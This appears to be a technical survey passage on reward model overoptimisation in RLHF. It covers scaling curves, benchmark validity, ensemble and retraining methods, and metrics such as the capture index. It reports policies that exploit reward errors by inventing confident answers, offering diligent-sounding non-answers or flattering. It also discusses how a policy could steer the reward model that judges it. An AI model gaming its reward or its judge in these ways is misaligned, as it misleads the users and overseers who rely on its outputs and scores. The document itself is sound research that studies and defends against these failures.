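Here ε is the largest difference allowed between the two policies, Δ is the largest error in the reward, B measures the size of the features that describe the outputs, and T is the training time. The guarantee weakens very quickly as training continues. With ε at 0.01 and both Δ and B at 1, it requires the misjudged outputs to have a probability below about one in a million when T is 1, and below one in 24 billion when T is 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the policies may stay within ε of each other even when misjudged outputs are more probable than this.

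### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how much a policy improves when optimised against a learned reward before further optimisation makes it worse. They trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then optimised against the smaller models using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.

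They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence is approximately log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 samples. The gold score R, counted from the starting policy, closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

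α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains disappear. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/2β and has a height of α²/4β, so halving β doubles both the distance a policy can safely travel and the most it can gain. Larger reward models had smaller values of β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

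Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may not be right for the other. Adding a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this might depend on their training settings.

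Gao and colleagues also found some evidence, which they call weak, in favour of ordinary tests. Reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons seemed about equally robust to optimisation, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. However, the models all belonged to one family, and the held-out comparisons came from the same source as the training data, which is when average error should be most informative.

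Later experiments found the same general pattern in other settings. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reproduced it with openly available models, and with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong to imitate disagreement between people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended it to methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard, the reinforcement-learning formula fitted these methods well too, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

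Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K now stands for the KL divergence that the policy may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

In a simplified model, the true quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The best of n draws then exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of log n. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a larger gain than picking the best of 2M. Raising K beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks overoptimisation.

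Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by training reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold reward. They scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new requests and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n could reach. For the smallest model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M explained 99.0%, so this experiment barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms.

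Adding more comparisons improves safety slowly. Multiplying their number by 500, as this experiment did, raises √log M by only 40%. However, the experiment used no human labels and trained no policies. Its second optimisation method only reweighted responses that the starting policy had already generated, so it couldn't uncover faults in responses that only a trained policy would produce.

### What benchmark scores predict

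Developers choosing a reward model usually look at its score on a public benchmark. The most widely used early one, RewardBench, measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder and has 1,865 requests in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In five of the areas, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the requests came from real users and had not appeared in other tests. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1% but scored only 66.3% at checking whether a response followed precise instructions.

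Malik and colleagues report a strong correlation between these scores and best-of-n sampling results. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship between its own scores and best-of-n results on coding and mathematics. This makes sense because choosing among a few responses from an unchanged policy is close to what the benchmarks test.

The evidence is weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues call their scores a helpful signal, but they found that results could get much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base model families, so the highest-scoring reward model was not always the best one to train with. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared benchmark scores with training results and found a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench.

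Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain how an accurate reward model can produce poor results. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model ranks every response correctly but scores all the responses the policy is likely to write between 0.500 and 0.501, the policy gets almost no signal about which to prefer. They call the spread of scores over the policy's own responses the reward variance, and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A variance 1,000 times smaller therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. In best-of-n sampling the gaps don't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

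In their main experiment, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons used responses from the policy itself, and others came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They also built a reward model with perfect accuracy but low variance by shrinking the gaps between the gold reward's scores. They put all the reward models on a common scale and used each to train the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how well each property predicted the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training data.

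| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the gain in gold reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses | −0.51 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative figures depend partly on the specially built model, which is perfectly accurate but leads to slow learning, and Razin and colleagues note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. The comparison also included very few models. More generally, accuracy depends on whose responses the testers use. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback comparisons was 76% accurate on UltraFeedback but 59% accurate on the policy's responses. The one trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on UltraFeedback and 66% accurate on the policy's responses. A tester with only the public UltraFeedback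 data would have preferred the first model, although models with this pattern of accuracy were poor at training the policy and tended to cause overoptimisation.

Shang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, using 13 reward models to train each of four language models. They tested how well ordinary accuracy and several modified versions of it predicted the gain in gold reward. One version ignores a ranking mistake if the worse response scores below the policy's current average, since training will usually make such a response less likely. This version generally predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but no version had a correlation above 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

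Shang and colleagues also show that a wrong reward can speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response was worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response was much more likely at the start, a policy trained on these true rewards settled on it for a long time. When they changed the reward for the mediocre response to −1, which ordinary accuracy would count as a mistake, the policy went straight to the best one.

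These low correlations don't prove that accurate reward models favour the wrong outputs, because the gain in gold reward over a short training run also depends on how fast the policy learns. A policy may learn slowly from a reward model that tracks the intended goal perfectly. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given gold score with less KL divergence, while those trained with less accurate ones could lead early on and then level off or decline. The later part of training matters most for detecting drift, and a short run may not reach it. Liu and colleagues add that reward models often become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format changes, so a good benchmark score may not carry over to a new use.

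### Searching for overrated outputs

Testers can look for bad overestimates directly by checking the highest-scoring answers, because the reward model tends to rank its worst mistakes at the top. In the inventions example, if they sample 1,000 answers and ask a person to check only the one with the highest score, they have a 63% chance of finding an invention. Checking answers at random would take 1,000 human judgements to give the same chance.

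Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into a procedure called ReQueST. It checks a reward model on imagined behaviour before any agent acts on it:

1. Record random behaviour in the environment, and train a model that can predict what follows from each action.
2. Use that model to construct sequences of behaviour that the reward model scores very highly.
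3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain the reward model on the labels, and repeat until the person is satisfied with its scores.

High-scoring sequences reveal outputs that the reward model overrates. ReQueST also constructs sequences with very low scores, sequences unlike anything in the training data, and sequences about which several reward models disagree. In each case it looks for the sequence τ that maximises

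J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J is the property that the testers want, such as a high predicted reward, and p(τ) is how plausible the predictive model considers the sequence.

In a simple navigation task, the resulting reward model correctly identified 100% of the unsafe states, and the agent that used it never entered one. The methods that Reddy and colleagues compared it with didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents that used them failed 75% of the time. The agents started from different positions in training and deployment, so the reward model had to work in situations that were rare in the original data.

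The weight λ is hard to set. If it is zero, the search may produce sequences that no person can interpret and that would never occur in the real world. If it is large, the search stays close to familiar behaviour and can miss the strange cases that the test is meant to find. The search also can't accurately construct anything the predictive model hasn't learned. For example, if the robot's random behaviour never included opening the cupboard, the model may be unable to predict what shoving toys into it looks like.

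Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, who always gave the correct label. A real owner might label a video that ends with a bare floor as good, and retraining would then strengthen the mistake. The search finds outputs that score highly, but a person still has to recognise which are bad.

The test must also search at least as hard as training will. If one answer in a million is an invention, taking the best of 1,000 samples reveals one only 0.1% of the time, but a policy whose training amounts to choosing among a million answers would probably find one. A clean result therefore holds only up to the amount of optimisation the test applied. It also holds only for the version of the reward model tested, because the next update could raise the score of an output that was harmless before.

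### Disagreement within an ensemble

A cheaper test needs no human labels at the time of checking. Developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, and look for outputs that the models score differently. ReQueST measures this disagreement as the average KL divergence between each model's prediction and the average prediction. Suppose one of two models gives a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other gives it 10%. The average is 50%, and the disagreement is 0.37. If both give it 10%, the disagreement is zero, even if the step is unsafe.

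*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used disagreement during optimisation as well as measuring it. One method takes the lowest score that any member gives. Another subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

score = average of the members' scores − λ · variance of the members' scores

where λ now sets the size of the penalty. Suppose four of the robot's five reward models score the cupboard at 10 and the fifth scores it at 2, while all five score the shelves at 8. The average for the cupboard is 8.4, so a robot that used plain averages would choose it. The variance is 10.24, so with λ at 0.5 the cupboard's score falls to about 3.3, and the robot chooses the shelves. Taking the lowest score gives the same choice.

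Both methods prevented overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning they reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a penalty 20 times larger, and the policy performed much worse. These results fit the bound that Buckman and colleagues prove, because both methods reduce overestimates but underrate some good outputs as a result.

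Taking the lowest score works only if at least one member doesn't overrate the output. In these experiments, the five members started from the same pretrained language model and had the same training data. They differed only in random details, such as the order of that data. The wrong labels were also random, so they didn't consistently bias the members towards any particular kind of bad output.

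Real feedback can contain systematic errors. If the owner's approval scores lead all five reward models to rate the cupboard at 10, the variance is zero, the lowest score is also 10, and both methods choose the cupboard. Training a larger ensemble on the same scores wouldn't help.

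## What repeated retraining does to a reward model

New labels can correct some mistakes that every member of an ensemble shares. Whether repeated retraining brings the reward model closer to the intended goal depends on how developers use the data, because the policy now produces the outputs used to train the reward model that scores it.

The retraining loop can help a great deal. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 was invented and cited fake references, and the reward model overrated such answers. Among 1,000 comparisons of the original policy's answers, only about two would pair an invented answer with an honest one. If developers then select the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples, 63% of the selected answers are invented, and the next 1,000 comparisons contain about 465 such pairs. If the labellers can recognise invented answers, retraining on these comparisons will correct the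 mistake.

Repeated retraining can also undo the correction. Once the reward model scores inventions correctly, the policy stops writing them, so the third batch of comparisons contains almost none. If developers train the next reward model on that batch alone, it will have little evidence that inventions are bad and may overrate them again.

### Four rounds with an outside judge

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi measured the effect of this loop in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per setting, except for one setting that had four seeds. They tracked the gold score on 2,000 unseen instructions throughout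 and varied three decisions.

| Decision | Options | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons to train on | The latest round's, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | All of them |
| Which reward to optimise | The latest model's score, the average or lowest score of all models so far, or one model with averaged weights | Little difference with the smallest reward models |
| Where the policy starts each round | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The original policy |

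In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. Each later round restarted from the original policy. By the fourth, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences, regardless of which comparisons the reward model was trained on. Training on all the comparisons gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained in every setting.

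Keeping the comparisons from every round helps partly because it adds data, so the fourth reward model learns from four times as many comparisons as the first. But fresh data also helped on its own. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest comparisons avoided the collapse, even though it had no more data than the first-round model. The main difference was that its comparisons came from a policy that had already been optimised.

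The starting policy mattered just as much. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to prolonged optimisation, which left the policy with too little variety in its outputs to recover. Starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and trained policies gave steady improvement on average, but the most badly overoptimised runs didn't recover. A policy can therefore keep behaving badly after its reward model has improved, so poor behaviour in a late round doesn't prove that the latest reward model has drifted.

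Combining the reward models helped little at 70 million parameters. At 160 million, using their average or lowest score worked almost as well by the fourth round as training on all the comparisons.

The study also compared the distribution of each reward model's scores with that of the gold scores, after rescaling both to the same mean and spread. In every round, the mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far enough, which couldn't be seen from average scores alone. This measure can miss errors because it doesn't compare the scores response by response. If the gold model scores two responses at 3 and 1 and the reward model scores them at 1 and 3, the distributions are identical even though the rankings are opposite.

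The loop may not settle down. A reward model is performatively stable if optimising a policy against it and then retraining it on that policy's outputs produces the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning generally violates this condition. In the toys example, raising the cupboard's rating from 7.9 to 8.1 changed the robot's behaviour completely.

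### The policy as leader

Stability also doesn't imply that the reward model is right. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that ordinary retraining can settle in a bad place even when every label is correct. They describe the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy is the leader, and the reward model responds by fitting the data that the policy produces. If θ stands for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's, the leader's problem is to

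choose θ to maximise J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

J is the usual objective, the average score minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's training loss on the policy's outputs.

Suppose the household robot puts away k things each evening. The owner likes this until the robot starts putting away things she is still using. The true value of an evening is 10k − k², which peaks at 25 when k is five and falls to zero when k is ten. The reward model has a single weight w and scores the evening at wk. Each night the makers retrain it until its score for that evening is exactly right, which makes w equal to 10 − k. If w is positive, the robot puts away one more thing the next evening.

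| Things put away | True worth | Weight after retraining | Score for one more | True worth of one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 | 24 |
| 7 | 21 | 3 | 24 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

After every update, the reward model is perfectly accurate about the robot's current behavior, but it always overestimates the value of the next step. The robot therefore continues past the best point and stops only at ten, where its work is worth nothing.

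A robot that took the retraining into account would stop at five. Ignoring the KL penalty, its score is wk, and w itself falls by 1 for each extra thing. The full effect of one more thing on the score is therefore

w + k · (change in w) = (10 − k) − k = 10 − 2k

With seven things, the first part is +3 and the second is −7. Standard algorithms such as PPO use only the first part because they treat the reward model as fixed while training the policy.

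Gauthier and colleagues derive the general version. A policy that fully accounted for retraining would maximise an effective reward,

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨ g, I(x, y) ⟩

where x is the request and y the response. I(x, y) is the response's influence, meaning how the reward model's parameters would shift if retraining gave that response slightly more weight. It equals −H⁻¹∇ℓ, where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on that response and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. The vector g is the direction in which a change of parameters would raise the policy's average score fastest. The second term is therefore positive when producing the response would make the reward model more generous to the policy later.

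Dropping this term causes a failure they call "alignment collapse". They describe it partly as retraining that reinforces the errors the policy exploits, and partly as retraining that corrects one overestimate after the policy has already started exploiting another. The robot illustrates the second pattern, because each night's retraining corrects the previous overestimate but the reward model still wrongly treats more as better.

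Adding the missing term isn't obviously safe, since it rewards a policy for influencing its judge. It helps in the robot's case because retraining always brings the score for the current behaviour back to its true value, so the robot can keep a high score only by behaving well. If a policy can fool its labellers, the same term could encourage it to do so. Gauthier and colleagues themselves observe that flattery would be the best strategy for a policy that could steer its reward model into overrating it.

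### Testing the correction

The derivation assumes that the reward model trains nearly to completion between policy updates, and that its loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point, so retraining on the same data always leads to the same reward model. The losses of large neural networks generally aren't strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked a small network at 81 points during training and found that its loss curved downwards in at least one direction at all of them.

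They also couldn't use the exact correction on large models, because it requires inverting H. Their method, foresighted policy optimisation, considers only how training on a response would change the score of that same response. If U is the true worth, the simplified correction is

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²

This lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones, with larger changes where retraining would move the score more. In the small network, it pointed in nearly the same direction as a version that included the inverse of H, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. However, this shows only that the two approximations agree, and neither has to match the true effect of retraining when the loss isn't convex.

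U is unknown in practice, so a second version of the method estimates the error from the last two copies of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score from 9 to 7, the old score was probably too high, and the method lowers the score below 7.

In one simulation, the policy chose a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which affected the true worth, and a linear reward model scored it. Ordinary retraining pushed the policy further into the irrelevant dimensions, and its true worth fell. In another, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units. Ordinary retraining approached the best point and then drifted away. With the simplified correction, the policy ended close to the best point in both simulations, and the result in the second held across five random seeds. Both corrections used the true worth directly,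 but real developers wouldn't have access to it.

Widening the reward model's layers from 32 to 256 units also largely eliminated the collapse under ordinary retraining. Training the narrow network on the entire history let the policy approach the best point, but training it on only the latest 500 samples didn't reliably help.

The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, as the policy. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to one request, the reward model chose one, and the policy learned to imitate it. A frozen copy of the original Llama model provided the labels by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the responses. Another model then judged the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

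| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the labeller's judgement, against ordinary retraining | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction using the last two reward models, against ordinary retraining | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first result is larger but harder to interpret, because that version consulted the labeller when choosing among the eight responses and ordinary retraining did not. The labeller also preferred text to which the original model assigned high probability, so the correction may have worked partly by keeping the policy close to where it started, as a KL penalty would. The second comparison is fairer, but it shows a modest advantage, and each method had only one training run. Neither comparison shows that ordinary retraining made the language model worse than it was at the start.

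### Why one study finds improvement and the other collapse

Both studies used outside evaluators that the policy couldn't influence, so the labels don't explain the difference. Their training setups differed in several other ways.

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |
| Data for each update | 1,000 new comparisons, plus all earlier ones in the best setting | The latest 50 samples | One new comparison at a time |
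| Policy at the start of a round | The original, in the best setting | The latest | The latest |
| Reward model | A whole network of 70 or 160 million parameters, trained afresh | Two layers of 32 units, trained continuously | Only the final scoring layer of a larger network, trained continuously |

Each of these differences favours Wolf and colleagues' best setting. Resetting the policy stops it from moving a little further from the reward model's training data in every round, and keeping the old comparisons means the reward model still trains on examples of its earlier mistakes. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy rather than resetting it, their results looked much more like a collapse. Their study is also far shorter, so it can't rule out a decline that takes hundreds of rounds to appear.

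A reward model that is too simple to fit the data can still go wrong when its developers keep all of it. Suppose the robot's makers keep every evening's data from the first thing onwards and fit the single weight to all of it by least squares. The good early evenings keep the weight positive for longer, so the robot goes as far as thirteen things, with a true worth of −39, before the weight turns negative. A reward model with a second weight, for k², could fit the owner's wishes exactly after two evenings with different numbers of things. Real developers don't know in advance which of these situations they are in. A warning sign would be a reward model that fits the latest data well but fits the older data worse after each round.

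### Reweighting the old comparisons

Fresh labels are expensive, so Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons but change how much each one counts. A reward model that is too simple to be right everywhere has to make its mistakes somewhere. Ordinary training puts them where the original policy seldom goes, even with unlimited data, and the new policy may go there often. The remedy is to multiply each comparison's loss by

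w = [ π_new(A) · π_new(B) ] / [ π_old(A) · π_old(B) ]

where A and B are the two responses and π gives each policy's probability of producing them. This technique is called importance weighting. In the KL penalty example, the robot's use of the cupboard rose from 50% to 73%. A comparison of two cupboard recordings would then count about 2.1 times as much as before, one of two shelf recordings 0.3 times, and one of each 0.8 times.

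Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reweighted reward model approaches the best one available for the new policy. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the largest weight, which can be enormous for text. If a policy makes each of 100 words 10% more likely, the whole response becomes nearly 14,000 times more likely. Weights that large could let a few comparisons dominate the training, so Ackermann and colleagues shrink them, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001.

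They tested the method on summarising forum posts, with an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model as the judge. The figures below show how often the gold model scored the policy's summary above a reference summary.

| Policy | Ordinary training | Three stages with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 47.3% | 75.4% |
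| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 64.9% | 79.8% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. On a chatbot task the gains were only about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, replaced the gold reward model as both labeller and judge, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this improvement probably comes from a change other than the reweighting. At each stage, Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, changing only the KL reference raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The KL change alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the gain. Raising the weights to the power of 0.001 also turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so most comparisons must have counted almost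 equally.

Reweighting also can't add information. If none of the original comparisons contains an invention, no set of weights will teach the reward model about inventions. Reweighting can help a reward model use its limited capacity on the outputs the policy now produces, but only new labels can correct a mistake that the old data never covered.

### Reward models that supply their own labels

Some systems do without outside labels altogether. Suppose the robot's reward model scores the cupboard at 3 and the shelves at 2, and then labels its own training comparisons. By the usual formula, it gives the cupboard a 73% chance of being preferred. The effect of training depends on the label:

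- If the owner prefers the shelves, the error is 0.73 − 0 = 0.73, and the update lowers the cupboard's score relative to the shelves.
- If the reward model labels its own higher-scoring option as the winner, the error is 0.73 − 1 = −0.27, and the update raises the cupboard's score even further.
- If it uses its own probability of 73% as the label, the error is zero and nothing changes.

Training a reward model on its own winners makes it more confident but not more correct. As the reward gap grows from one point to three, the training loss falls from 0.31 to 0.05, which looks like progress. With the KL penalty's weight at 1, the robot's use of the cupboard rises from 73% to 95%. The foresighted correction wouldn't help either, because it assumes the label is correct and would therefore become a bonus for the cupboard.

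*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that retrains the reward model after each policy update, treating the responses the model scored highest and lowest for each request as winner and loser. A simple version updated only the reward model's scoring layer. On a dialogue task with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, this raised the win rate slightly, from 30.2% to 31.8% with one training algorithm and from 32.6% to 33.9% with another. On summarisation, it lowered the win rate from about 75% to 67% with both algorithms. Self-labelling alone can't explain the fall, because further training on trusted preference labels before reinforcement learning led to a similar one.

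Their full method, R2M, adds the policy's hidden states to the reward model's input. These are the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing a response. Huang and colleagues found that the states tend to be more alike when two responses have the same preference label than when their labels differ. R2M trains the scoring layer and a small component that uses the hidden states, and it leaves the rest of the reward model frozen. An extra term in the loss widens the gaps between scores.

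| Measure | Fixed reward model | R2M |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, which carry an AI model's preference labels, with a Qwen 2.5 policy | 72.3% | 77.4% |
| The same, with a Llama 3 policy | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| Dialogue win rate, Llama 3 | 30.2% | 38.2% |
| Summarisation win rate | 75.3% | 81.6% |

The hidden states seem to be essential. When the researchers replaced them with random noise, the dialogue win rate fell to 26.4%, below the result with a fixed reward model. Adding them without any retraining also made results worse. So a retraining loop without new outside labels can improve a reward model if it has another source of information. But the policy now affects its score through its internal states as well as its words, which could give it another way to get high scores without better responses. Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons wouldn't necessarily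 reveal this.

Self-rewarding language models use the same network to write responses and to judge them. Training such a model to write differently can also change how it judges, even if nobody trains the judging directly. Wolf and colleagues got their best results by resetting the policy while keeping an improved reward model, but that is not straightforward here because the two share their parameters. Gauthier and colleagues leave analyzing this case to future work.

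Repeated retraining may improve a reward model, because recognising a good answer can be easier than writing one. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that judges responses improved its RewardBench score through repeated training on synthetic comparisons. The benefit should be greatest when the judge uses a fact that the writer didn't, such as the result of running a program. If the judge only repeats the writer's assumption that a bare floor means a tidy home, every round of training will strengthen that assumption, and nothing in the loop could contradict it.

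## Detecting a growing gap while updates continue

Developers of a system that keeps learning can't wait until training ends to find out whether its learned reward has gone wrong. They need a metric they can calculate every few updates and a rule for when to stop and investigate. For example, they can compare the rise in the reward model's score with the rise in a more trusted score over the same period.

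### Rent and the capture index

Two judges may use different scales, so the makers can't simply subtract one score from the other. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, first standardise both. They take a fixed set of reference responses, subtract each judge's average score on that set, and divide by the spread of its scores. If z_p is the standardised score from the reward model and z_g is the standardised gold score, then

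rent = z_p − z_g

capture index = 1 − (gain in z_g) / (gain in z_p)

The capture index is 0 if the gold score has risen as much as the reward model's score, 1 if the gold score hasn't risen at all, and above 1 if it has fallen. Wang, Du and colleagues calculate the index only once the reward model's score has risen by at least 0.25. If that score had risen by only 0.05, an error of 0.03 in the gold score would shift the index by 0.6.

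Suppose the household robot's makers standardise a careful inspector's scores and the reward model's scores on 200 jobs from the robot's first week. By the end of March, the reward model's average score has risen by 1.0 and the inspector's by 0.9, so the capture index is 0.1. By the end of June, the gains are 2.0 and 1.2, and the index is 0.4. But between March and June, the reward model's score rose by 1.0 and the inspector's by only 0.3, so 70% of the new gain was rent. The good early months lower the overall index, so the makers should also calculate it over the most recent period alone.

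Wang, Du and colleagues trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters for 600 steps, using the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models as the gold score. In one run, the capture index rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. The gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, so nearly all of the later gain was rent. Across four combinations of policy and reward model, the final index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66.

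In the overoptimisation curves of earlier studies, the gold score eventually fell. Here it fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. An alarm triggered by a fall in the gold score might therefore never have sounded, even in runs where more than half of the total gain was rent. Noise can also look like a fall, because the highest of many noisy readings is usually too high. In simulations with no real decline, subtracting the final score from the highest reading gave an average "fall" of 0.09, which smoothing reduced to 0.02.

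The reward model stayed fixed during these runs, so the gap grew because the policy was finding old errors, not because of drift. When the reward model is changing too, the makers can distinguish the two causes by scoring the robot's new jobs with the original reward model and the old reference jobs with the latest one. If rent on the new jobs is high even under the original model, the robot has found an old mistake. If the old cupboard jobs score higher under the latest model than under the original, and the inspector's scores for them haven't risen, the reward model has drifted. The makers have to check groups of jobs rather than the average over the whole reference set, because standardising the latest model on that set makes its average rent zero.

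### What the reward models paid for

Two of the reward models in this study, one built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.2, learned from the same pool of comparisons and had the same accuracy on held-out ones, 79.8%. An ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them, but they produced policies with opposite faults.

Wang, Du and colleagues asked each trained policy 300 factual questions and another 300 about nonexistent studies, laws, novels and other items. An honest answer to a question in the second set is that the model can't verify the item.

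| Policy and reward model | Capture index at step 600 | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen reward model | 0.41 | 10% | 97% |
| Llama policy, Qwen reward model | 0.61 | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen policy, Llama reward model | 0.43 | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy, Llama reward model | 0.66 | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model scored confident, made-up answers 0.46 to 0.73 standard deviations higher than answers that honestly admitted uncertainty, so policies trained on it made up answers almost every time. The Llama model rewarded signs of diligence, and policies trained on it learned to explain how to look up an answer without giving one.

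Flattery showed a different pattern. When a user suggested a wrong answer, responses that adopted it scored about the same on the reward model as responses that didn't, but had a much lower gold score. These responses therefore had high rent, yet training hardly made them more common. High rent on a type of response shows that the reward model is missing something, but the policy will move towards such responses only if the reward model also scores them higher than the alternatives.

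More training data helped lower the capture index. When the researchers selected the best of 64 responses instead of training a policy, the index averaged 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000.

### Forecasting what an edit will do

Developers who find a fault like this usually edit the reward model, for example by adding a penalty or retraining it on better data. They then have to train a policy to see whether the edit worked. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, try to predict the result from samples of the current policy. Let f be any measurable feature of a response, such as its length, and let Δr be the new reward model's score for that response minus the old one's. Their forecast is

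change in the average of f ≈ κ · average over requests of Cov(f, Δr)

The covariance is over the policy's different responses to the same request. It is positive if the edit favours responses with more of the feature. The number κ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains, and the researchers estimate it from earlier runs.

Suppose a policy writes four answers to a request, with lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and only the two longest have headers. An edit raises their scores by 1 and 2 and leaves the other two alone. The covariance between length and Δr is

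(300 × 1 + 400 × 2) / 4 − 250 × 0.75 = 87.5

so the forecast is that answers will get longer, although nobody asked the new reward model to favour length.

An alternative is to delete the headers from an answer, measure how far its score falls under each reward model, and treat the difference between those drops as the change in the reward for headers. If that reward had risen by 1, the forecast for length would use only the covariance between length and headers, which is 50. It would miss the extra point that the longest answer received for something other than its headers. This method also assumes that the values of separate features add together, which they often don't.

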